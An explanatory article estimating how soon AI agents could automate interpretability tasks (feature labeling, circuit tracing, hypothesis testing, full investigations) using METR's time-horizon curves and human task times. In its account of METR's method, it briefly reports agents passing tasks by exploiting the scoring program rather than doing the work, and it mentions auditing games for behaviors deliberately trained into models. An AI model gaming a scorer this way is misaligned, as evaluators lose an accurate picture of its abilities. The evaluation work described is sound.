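# How soon AI agents could automate interpretability research, task by task

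## The tasks that make up interpretability research, and what it means to automate one

Interpretability researchers try to work out what information a neural network holds at each stage of its computation, and how that information leads to the output. People have done most of this work by hand. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) describes it as a cycle of forming hypotheses, designing experiments and refining conclusions, in which human expertise becomes the bottleneck. AI agents have begun to take over some of the work. These are language models that work on a task in steps, using tools such as a code editor, without a person directing each step. Which parts of the work can agents do now, and when could they do the rest?

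### Activations, features and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can read these numbers exactly, but they have to work out what the numbers mean. This is hard because a single neuron, which contributes one number to the list, often responds to several unrelated concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the leading explanation, which is still a hypothesis. It is called superposition, and it holds that models encode more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts have to share neurons.

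Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity, in effect a pattern across many neurons, that tends to stand for one recognizable concept. A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite the activations *h* at one place in the model as a sum:

*h* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

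Each *d* is the direction of one feature, each *z* measures how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant. Training pushes the sum to match *h* while keeping nearly all the *z* values at zero, so that only a few features are active on any one token. The list of features can be very long, and *SAESCIENTIST-BENCH* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs with 131,072 features for a single layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google.

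Features and larger components, such as attention heads, which move information between tokens, affect features in later layers. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together produce a particular behavior. To test whether a component contributes, researchers make causal interventions, which means they change the model's internal activity and observe the effect on its output. They may set a feature to zero or replace its value with the one it had on a different prompt. They may also add a multiple of its direction to the activations, which is called steering.

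### One question, four tasks

Suppose a user asks a model in English where to eat in Lisbon, and the model answers in Portuguese. Why did it switch languages? This example is invented, but researchers have studied similar real cases.

A researcher might begin by looking at which features are active as the model starts its answer, and find one that stands out but that nobody has labeled. Feature labeling takes the feature and the texts on which it is most active, and produces a short description, such as "text in Portuguese". Barez and colleagues set out a standard way to score the description. One language model writes it, and a second, given only the description, predicts how active the feature will be on new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activity, and no person needs to take part in the process. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in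 Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents a more demanding version called InterpAgent, which ties each proposed description to concrete tests and refines it over several rounds.

A high score of this kind means that the description fits when the feature is active, but it doesn't measure what the feature does. Tan and colleagues had agents work in the opposite direction, finding the feature that best represents a given concept. One of their 20 concepts was Portuguese. Steering with the experts' reference feature changed the model's two-sentence self-introduction from English to Portuguese. Four of the ten agents tested submitted features that induced no Portuguese on any of six test instructions.

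Circuit tracing starts from a model's behavior on one prompt or a set of prompts and produces an account of which components produce that behavior, how they connect and what each one does. For the Lisbon question, the account might run from features for the city, through features for the Portuguese language, to features that promote Portuguese words, with a separate path supplying the restaurants. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced something similar in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had the model complete a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same features handled the meaning in all three languages, while other features tracked which language the prompt was in. When the researchers replaced the features for one language with those for another, the model gave the equivalent answer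 in the new language.

Their method shows why a traced circuit is at first a hypothesis. They built a replacement model that approximates the original with 30 million features, computed how strongly those features influenced one another on a single prompt, and removed the weak links. The resulting graph describes the replacement model, so they had to intervene in the original to check whether the predicted effects occurred there. They estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

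Barez and colleagues list three tests for whether someone has found the right components. If the components are necessary, switching them off should make the Portuguese disappear. If they are sufficient, the Portuguese should remain when the researcher neutralizes everything else. If they are specific, interfering with them should leave other behaviors, such as arithmetic, mostly unchanged. The first two results mean little without a comparison against random sets of components of the same size.

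None of this establishes whether the description of each component is correct. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) say that software increasingly locates circuits by itself, but explaining the parts remains largely manual. They give an agent a circuit that has already been located, along with examples of the model's inputs and outputs, and ask it to return a role for every component and a description of what the whole circuit computes.

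By this point the researcher has an explanation, which is that features for the Portuguese language caused the Portuguese answer. But the question was about Lisbon, so a feature for Portugal as a subject would have been active too, and the researcher may have mistaken one for the other. Hypothesis testing takes an explanation, preferably with a rival that fits the same observations, and produces an experiment that can distinguish between them, a result, and a decision to keep, revise or drop the explanation. A simple experiment here is to measure the feature on Portuguese text that has nothing to do with Portugal and on English text about Portugal. Agents in the study by Tan and colleagues came up with such contrasts themselves. One of them, running on Kimi K3, found a feature with an activity of 26.33 on a Portuguese sentence about going to the market, 1.80 on the Spanish translation and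 zero on an English text about Portugal, a pattern that Portugal as a subject cannot explain.

Other rival explanations take more work to exclude. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?*, a study of models that switch language unprompted, identifies two interacting processes, one that maintains the intended language and one that represents meaning. The model may therefore have switched to Portuguese because the process maintaining English was weak, rather than because the pull toward Portuguese was unusually strong. To test this, a researcher could compare the activity of the neurons that maintain English on prompts where the model switches and prompts where it doesn't, then restore their usual activity on the prompts where it switches and see whether it answers in English.

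A test of this kind is sound if the experiment could have refuted the explanation, the code did what the plan called for, and the conclusion follows from the results. Each condition can fail separately. In the Portuguese task, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 wrote well-matched sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, but then submitted a feature that was more active on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). Khan and colleagues saw a related pattern in circuit explanation, where the stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations but went wrong afterwards, through incomplete test plans, code errors or hypotheses they never resolved.

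A full investigation begins with a question that nobody has yet made precise and ends with a conclusion that others can check. The Lisbon exchange would be one observation in it. The researcher would have to decide whether the interesting question is how models select a language or why they sometimes fail to stay in it, and then choose models, languages and controls that could answer that question.

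Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) did a study of this kind in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained their own models on five languages, varying the share of English from 20% to 90%, and then trained tools to extract the models' features. In the deeper models, they found that the middle layers use features common to all the languages, and that a small set of very frequently active features in the last layers drives the choice of output language. Suppressing those features for one language and adding another's made words in the second language much more likely, although getting the exact word typically took further adjustment. To test whether the shared features were really English ones, they trained a model with no English and found the same structure.

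Their results also have to fit with earlier work. Lindsey and colleagues changed the output language by editing features in the first few layers. Harrasse and colleagues saw early features of that sort in particular contexts, such as after an opening quotation mark, but not consistently. No scoring program determines whether this is a contradiction, a difference between models or an effect of the chosen prompts, so a researcher has to judge. Reviewers ask whether a finding holds when the random seed, wording or model changes, and whether the study has addressed the obvious alternative explanations. Harrasse and colleagues acknowledge that their models are small, that they relied on one method of splitting text into tokens, and that the work took thousands of GPU-hours, which may keep others from repeating it.

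### Three meanings of "automatable"

A time horizon measures an agent's ability in human working time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines the 50% horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, timed on human experts, at which an agent should succeed half the time. The horizon represents the amount of human labor an agent can replace, not how long the agent can keep working alone, according to a note for METR by one of the method's main authors (2026).

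A task is automatable in the weakest sense if an agent succeeds at it half the time. Such an agent can still be very useful when its failures are easy to spot, because someone can run it again and discard the bad attempts.

An agent must succeed much more reliably if its work is to go unchecked, and no single percentage defines how reliably. METR also reports an 80% horizon, but a labeler that was right 80% of the time would leave about 26,000 wrong descriptions among the 131,072 features of one Gemma layer. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, notes that the length of task an agent can handle depends strongly on the reliability required. Barez and colleagues warn that an automated explainer can also make the same systematic mistake on every feature it analyzes. They propose that experts review a random sample, for example 5%, without knowing which explanations have already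 passed other checks.

The remaining sense is matching an expert in quality, which a success rate may not show. In the study by Tan and colleagues, agents submitted features for the experimenters to grade. On separating texts that express a concept from texts that do not, the best agent came close to the features chosen by experts, averaging 92.91 out of 100 against their 98.92. On steering the model toward the concept, the best agent fell far short, with 31.47 against 57.75. Even if agents matched experts, their work would still need checking, since experts publish mistakes too.

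### Why length may not settle the matter

Horizons depend on the kind of work, so timing people on each of the four tasks and comparing the results with the latest horizon would not reliably show what agents can do. METR's main measurements come from software tasks. When METR applied the same method to other kinds of work, horizons were fairly similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight (METR, 2026). The software curve is probably a fair guide to the parts of interpretability that are ordinary programming. The other parts differ from programming in how easily anyone can check the results and in how much judgment the work takes.

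In March 2025 Anthropic reported that understanding one of its traced circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. A programmer can usually run a test to check a bug fix. For a circuit explanation, the nearest equivalent is often a comparison with what experts have published, and Haklay and colleagues found several problems with that comparison. Agents may remember the published answer instead of working it out. Two valid explanations can differ in their level of detail. The published answer can also be doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, as attending to the previous token, but across 150 examples the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Without a quick check, an agent cannot retry until it passes, and a person may need much of the original few hours to review its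 answer.

Someone also has to judge whether 42% is enough to justify that attention head's name, which rival explanations are worth testing, and when to stop collecting evidence. Benchmark designers tend to make some of these decisions in advance. Tan and colleagues gave their agents the concept, the layer and the measuring tool, and Khan and colleagues gave theirs a circuit that was already located. An agent's score on such a benchmark covers only the work left after those choices.

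## How time horizons are measured, and where they stand

When METR measures time horizons, it similarly defines each task, writes the instructions and supplies a scoring program in advance, so that people and agents attempt the same task.

### Timing people

In January 2026 METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 157 come from a collection called HCAST, 66 are short software tasks, and 5 are larger problems from a research engineering benchmark called RE-Bench. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives looking up a fact, implementing a function and training a classifier as typical tasks.

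METR hires people who work in these fields, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. About four people typically attempt each task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a single very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), whereas the ordinary average is two and a half.

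These people know little about the project when they start. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and thinks its times probably overstate what a professional would need in a familiar code base. An interpretability researcher who has studied one model for a year might trace a circuit in an afternoon, while an equally skilled newcomer might take several days. The newcomer's time is the one to compare with METR's horizons, because the insider's shorter time would make agents look closer to doing the job than they are.

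METR treats a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. By the same rule, labeling all 131,072 features in one layer of Gemma is a short task, even if it would take one person months. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. Much of circuit tracing and hypothesis testing works this way.

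### Running agents and fitting the curve

METR gives the model software that lets it use tools and act in steps, then runs this agent on each task six to eight times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent got a passing score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. After correcting for these runs, METR has a success rate for each task and can compare it with the time the task takes humans.

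Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve. If *L* is the length of the task in human time, the probability of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*L*/*h*)^*β*)

When *L* equals *h*, *L*/*h* is 1 and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* determines how steeply *p* falls as *L* increases. For each agent, METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks, so that no single family dominates the result.

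The 80% horizon follows from the same curve. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives 1 + (*L*/*h*)^*β* = 1.25, so (*L*/*h*)^*β* = 1/4, and therefore

*L* = *h*(1/4)^(1/*β*)

In a March 2026 analysis, for example, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. The figures there imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. These differ by a factor of a little over 10, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.6. With that slope, the curve predicts success on 91% of attempts at a 15-minute task and 33% at a 40-hour task. The 90% horizon would be about 18 minutes and the 99% horizon about 20 seconds.

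That last number should not be taken literally. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. But the calculation shows how much the required reliability matters, since an agent with a 12-hour horizon may still be unfit for ten-minute jobs that nobody checks.

The curve for Opus 4.6 is also probably flatter than it should be. A logistic curve implies near-certain success on very easy tasks, but models occasionally fail them. A few such failures flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR tested this by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon rose to more than 2 hours. The gap between the two horizons was narrower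 for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original estimates for it as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5.

An agent can also have a 50% success rate overall without having a 50% chance of success on each task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning the agent and keeping the good attempts would have helped only on the tasks with mixed results.

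### The record up to May 2026

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., March 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure for METR. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Recent progress looked faster when METR moved to version 1.1 and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old suite, and the doubling time for models since 2024 was 89 days.

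The time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, mainly because METR had changed the set of tasks, not because it had discovered anything new about the models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The table gives METR's version 1.1 estimates for five models. Cotra, who works at METR, gives the interval for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

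| Model | When METR first listed it | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5.3 to 66 h |

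METR calculated the first four figures in the table before March 2026, when it corrected a mistake in the fitting. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was probably somewhat larger than the table shows.

METR computes the intervals by repeatedly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve each time. The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because the suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so METR had no tasks near the interval's upper end of 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next major model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. That result is best read as a horizon of at least 16 hours.

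### The November 2026 update

METR needed longer tasks. It published its next set of results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added some tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite and others that were more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

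The exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This doubling time, about 110 days, is between the 131 and 89 days that METR found on version 1.1 for different periods. Cotra's January 2026 forecast for the end of the year had a median of 24 hours, with about a one in five chance of more than 40 hours, roughly a working week.

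METR's headline figure is usually for 50% reliability. If GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell as gradually with task length as Opus 4.6's, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. Astra's success rate may well fall more steeply, so this estimate only shows roughly how far apart the two horizons could be.

The judgment tasks are more informative about interpretability. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the proposals. Designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth measuring and finding a test that a model cannot pass for the wrong reason. An interpretability researcher has to do much the same to separate a feature for the Portuguese language from a feature for Portugal.

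Press accounts of the results disagree. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both could be true if a proposal can meet METR's bar without its staff wanting to use it. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar, which is hard to reconcile with the rating for Opus 5.5. The accounts are consistent with substantial improvement over the year, but none describes an agent that reliably designs good evaluations.

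In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already used a set of rated conceptual arguments in September, when it tested Opus 5.5 before its release. No program can settle how good such an argument is, so the models' ratings have to be compared with human ones. It is similarly hard to judge whether the evidence supports an explanation of a circuit, although an experiment can at least rule out some explanations.

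METR's Matt Putz expects trends on judgment tasks to remain hard to establish. Calculating a doubling time requires a series of comparable measurements, and a rating such as "borderline above the bar" has no obvious conversion into hours. The 3.6-month doubling time therefore cannot be applied to these tasks, even though models have improved at them.

### How far the estimates could move

The weakest data are the human completion times for the longest tasks. In version 1.1, METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of tasks in the whole suite have no valid measured time.

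Even measured times are noisy. METR found that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded times will be there partly because their times came out too high by chance, so an agent that completes them gets credit for longer tasks than it actually completed.

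METR estimated how much noise in the human times affects the horizon by adding more noise, observing how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this lowered the 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method extrapolates beyond the data, and METR could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. A cruder check, which treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, reduced the horizons of recent models by only 10 to 15%.

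Other errors work in the opposite direction. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data in November and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. This is probably because people who give up would often have needed longer than those who finished, so averaging only the successful times underestimates how long tasks take. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

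The doubling time moved by less than 10% in all these variations. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, and the doubling time stays the same. The effect on dates is also modest. At one doubling every 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which agents reach a given horizon by a little over four months.

An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. If METR did, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and METR would be understating the best models' horizons and the speed of progress. The bias from noisy times on the longest tasks in the suite would make it overstate both.

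METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of the statistics. About 15% of the version 1.1 tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench. Leaving these out reduced the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model did very well on a few of the RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign the model had memorized them. METR suspects the drop shows how much a few tasks can matter. *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar point about an earlier version, where only 14 tasks lay in the range that determined the horizons of the best models at the time. A developer could raise its model's measured horizon a lot by training on the kinds of problem in that range, such as cybersecurity, without making the model much better at anything else.

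METR also tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The version that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit used the same slope for every model, which is some reason to distrust the very wide gap between Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons.

### Whether a longer task is a harder one

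All of these fits assume that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Each tenfold increase in human time, such as from 3 minutes to 30 or from 30 minutes to 5 hours, should then add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models by replacing the logarithm with a flexible curve fitted to the data. The curve can rise faster in some places than in others, but it never falls.

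The curve was nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that range, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AIs, so an AI that could do the short ones could often do the longer ones too. Outside that range, the relationship between task length and difficulty was close to what METR assumes. The new statistical model also predicted results on unseen data better than METR's method did.

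On version 1.1, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of an hour. Between 2023 and early 2025, horizons therefore crossed the flat stretch, and some of the rapid growth in that period may have required less improvement than it appears to have. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. Their result also gives no reason to discount the growth since then, which took place at horizons above 30 minutes.

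If the pattern in software carries over to interpretability, small differences in length between short tasks matter little. Knowing whether a person takes 5 minutes or 20 to label a feature would be almost no help in predicting how hard an agent will find it. The number of hours a person spends on a circuit should be a better guide, although individual tasks can still be much harder or easier for an agent than their length suggests.

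*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that people fail at long tasks too, so requiring 50% or 80% success at every length may hold agents to a standard that experts do not meet. The alternative is to find the task length at which agents become less reliable than people. By that measure, agents could reach human level around 2026 or 2027. METR has given these comparisons little weight because the people it hired had weak incentives to persist with long tasks, which is a good reason not to trust the exact dates. But the comparison is still sensible for interpretability, where experts often fail to explain a circuit.

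### Clean tasks and messy work

The most common objection to the curve is that the tasks do not resemble real work. METR includes a task only if it can specify the task completely and, in most cases, score it automatically. Work that depends on unwritten knowledge, other people or a changing goal is much less likely to qualify. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely people share the chart, often with the implication that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

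METR accepts most of this. It writes that an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can do 8 hours of a professional's ordinary work, and that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. Its original study found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in the suite. In later work, agents did substantially worse when METR judged the result as a whole instead of relying on a scoring program. Code can pass its tests and still be unusable, and an explanation of a circuit could likewise match most of an answer key while getting the mechanism wrong.

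METR and its critics disagree mainly about what the horizon measurements imply. METR treats the horizon as a measure of progress on a defined set of tasks and argues that the trend is informative even though the level does not transfer to other work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the trend is misleading too. For the same models at 80% reliability, Naam reports that horizons on the METR scale are 33 times those OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times those Google measured, and that the gap widens over time.

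Naam's figures for the METR side, however, are reconstructions from a different index of AI capabilities, not METR's own measurements. They put the 80% horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That is difficult to reconcile with a 50% horizon of about one working week unless the success curve is much steeper than it was for Opus 4.6, so some of the gap may come from the reconstruction. But the reconstruction would have to be wrong by more than a factor of 30 to remove the gap entirely, and METR's own results on messy tasks also point to a gap in the same direction.

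### Interpretability and the curve

METR's description of its suite does not mention interpretability. The public tasks METR discusses in its analysis of Opus 4.6 include fitting a formula to data, repairing a model's damaged embedding (the part that turns tokens into activations) and predicting how performance changes with model size. Repairing an embedding requires some understanding of a network's internals, but the agent is scored on whether the model works again and does not have to explain what any part of it represents. About 85% of the suite is private, so outsiders cannot rule out that it contains an interpretability task. Either way, there is no separate time horizon for interpretability work.

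The software curve could be far off for other kinds of work. METR compared domains and found similar exponential trends at very different levels, and it expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, so a model with a 12-hour software horizon would have a horizon of about 7 to 18 minutes on those tasks.

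Interpretability research probably doesn't fall at a single point in this range, because only part of it is ordinary programming. Deciding whether an experiment supports an explanation is more like METR's judgment tasks, for which there is no horizon. If some part of the work lagged as far behind software as operating a computer by sight does, but improved at the same pace as software, the delay would be 19 to 24 months at the current doubling time.

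## How long the same tasks take people

Placing an interpretability task on the software curve requires knowing how long the task takes a person. For software tasks, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* used more than 800 timed human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The evidence for interpretability tasks is much weaker, since the human times come from one sentence in an Anthropic post, the schedule of a training program, and guesses.

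### From minutes to months

To label a feature, a person reads a page or two of the text that activates it most, looks for what the passages have in common, writes a description and checks it against a few passages where the feature is inactive. A reasonable guess is that this takes 5 to 20 minutes. For comparison, one of METR's tasks, finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, takes people 9 minutes. Judging whether an existing label fits should be quicker, perhaps a minute or two, but that is also a guess.

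Anthropic said its researchers needed a few hours to trace circuits for a prompt of tens of words. Software had already produced the graph, so they spent those hours understanding it. If "a few" means 2 to 5, the task takes longer than writing a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes in METR's suite) and less time than rewriting a trading tool to run 30 times faster (8 hours).

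Those hours produced only a partial explanation. Anthropic said its method captured a fraction of the model's computation even on short, simple prompts, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If every attempt takes three hours and one in four works, each satisfying explanation takes about 12 hours. METR would still call this a three-hour task because it leaves out failed attempts. People also failed often in METR's data, succeeding in 286 of 558 attempts when the very short tasks are excluded.

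Tracing a circuit without such tools takes far longer. In a well-known 2022 study, Wang and colleagues examined how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, identifies indirect objects. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John hands a drink to someone, the model has to supply "Mary". The researchers traced this ability to 26 attention heads and worked out what each group of heads did. The work probably took several people a few months, though this is again a guess. It was closer to a full investigation than to reading one graph.

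The time needed to test a hypothesis depends on the experiment. In the Lisbon example, someone with working code might need two hours to compare a feature's activity on Portuguese text with its activity on English text about Portugal. Restoring the neurons that maintain English, with proper controls, could take days. Organizers of auditing games, in which people look for a behavior deliberately trained into a model, set time limits, but looking for a planted behavior is an unusual kind of hypothesis testing.

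The entry task for Neel Nanda's program at MATS, a training scheme for AI safety researchers, is a better guide to the upper end. Nanda leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. According to *Neel Nanda MATS Applications*, a 2025 call for applicants, candidates spent 12 to 20 hours on a research task and submitted a write-up. The task was a small investigation of a problem they chose themselves, so testing a single hypothesis should take less time. But 12 to 20 hours is the time the program allowed, and a good answer may need more or less.

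The best available figure for a full investigation comes from the same program. About 32 applicants entered a five-week exploration phase, and about eight of them went on to 12 weeks of research in Berkeley, or 480 hours each at 40 hours a week. Nanda has supervised more than 30 papers through MATS, so a small paper in roughly that time is realistic, although writing and revision may continue after the program ends. Four people working full time for 12 weeks would put in 1,920 hours, so 2,000 hours is a plausible guess for a substantial paper.

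### Placing the tasks on the curve

The predictions below use METR's logistic curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, the curve has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6. For GPT-6 Astra, which is closer to today's best models, the parameters are rougher, with an assumed 50% horizon of 40 hours and the same slope.

| Task | Human time | Basis for the time | Predicted success, Claude Opus 4.6 | Predicted success, GPT-6 Astra |
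|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling one feature | 5–20 min | Guess | 90–95% | 95–98% |
| Reading the circuit for one short prompt | 2–5 h | Anthropic's own report | 63–75% | 78–86% |
| Testing one hypothesis | 2–20 h | Guess, with a program's time limit as the upper end | 42–75% | 60–86% |
| Full investigation | 480–2,000 h | Program schedule, with a guess as the upper end | 4–10% | 9–18% |

These are predictions of how often an agent would succeed if interpretability tasks were as hard for it as software tasks of the same length. Experiments with agents on interpretability work can show where the predictions are wrong.

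The percentages would be uncertain even if the human times were exact, because the horizon of Opus 4.6 is uncertain. Cotra gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for it. Across that interval, with the slope held fixed, the model's predicted success rate ranges from 58% to 86% on a three-hour circuit and from 6% to 23% on a 480-hour investigation.

The slope affects the predictions most for the shortest and longest tasks. The GPT-5 horizons that tdo quotes imply a slope of about 0.8. With that slope, Opus 4.6 would fail on about 2% of five-minute labels instead of 5%, and its predicted success on a 480-hour investigation would drop from 10% to 5%. A steeper curve would also lower GPT-6 Astra's predicted success at 480 hours, from 18% to 12%. So the last row doesn't show that an agent can already do one research project in six.

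### Whose hours to count

Anthropic's researchers were reading graphs from a method they had developed, while METR's curve uses the times of newcomers. On problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents' performance on those problems was consistent with their measured horizons when task length was measured by the contractors' times, which is some evidence that newcomers' times are the right ones to use.

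If the same factor held for circuits, 2 to 5 hours for an insider would become 10 to 90 hours for a newcomer. Predicted success would drop from 63–75% to 23–53% for Opus 4.6, and from 78–86% to 38–70% for GPT-6 Astra. The true factor may well be smaller, since understanding a graph depends less on knowing a particular code base than fixing a bug does. Even a factor of two would lower predicted success for Opus 4.6 to 53–66%. The success rates in the table's circuit row are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

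The MATS times need less correction of this kind. The program accepted applicants of all backgrounds and experience levels, so many participants were probably closer to METR's newcomers than to Anthropic's researchers. But participants in the research phase had a mentor who could steer them away from a bad question. Neither an agent working alone nor a person timed under METR's conditions would have that help.

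Time estimates also depend on whether they include learning the tools. Suppose a newcomer needs a 40-hour week to learn the software and then three hours to read a circuit. The first circuit takes 43 hours in total, and the twentieth takes three. The curve puts Opus 4.6's chance of success at 32% for a 43-hour task and 70% for a three-hour task. Which figure applies to an agent depends on whether it starts from nothing or receives good notes and working code. Learning time makes little difference for a full investigation, where adding the five-week exploration phase raises the total from 480 to 680 hours but lowers the prediction for Opus 4.6 only from 10% to 8%.

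A training run can take two days but need only ten minutes of attention. Counting the two days as human time would make starting the run look like a hard task on the curve, which it usually isn't. It makes more sense to count only the time when someone is working, as METR did in its pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active human time to make a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model) run faster. The MATS schedule counts calendar weeks, so its 480 hours probably include some waiting and overstate the active work.

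The pilot also shows that how long a task takes a person now depends on which AI model they use. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. In March 2025, reading a circuit took a few hours, and Anthropic mentioned AI assistance with this step only as a possibility. A researcher with a good assistant might now take much less time. That wouldn't make the circuit a shorter task on METR's curve, because the AI would have done part of the work. Anyone who times interpretability tasks will now have to decide what AI help to allow and keep it the same for everyone.

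### One long task or many short ones

A million labels at five minutes each would take a person about 83,000 hours, or roughly 42 working years. If this counted as one long task, Opus 4.6 would have less than a 1% chance of completing it, according to the curve. Under METR's rule, it counts as a million short tasks. Opus 4.6 would have a 95% chance of success on each, so it would get around 50,000 labels wrong.

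The rule works less well when the labels have to fit together. Barez and colleagues say the known failures of SAEs include duplicated features and splitting, where several narrow features divide up one broader concept. Someone who sees only one of these features might give it a sensible name that fits its neighbors equally well. To tell them apart, a labeler has to compare them, and changing one name may require changing others. Multiples of five minutes don't measure this work properly because it is closer to the long, connected tasks in METR's suite.

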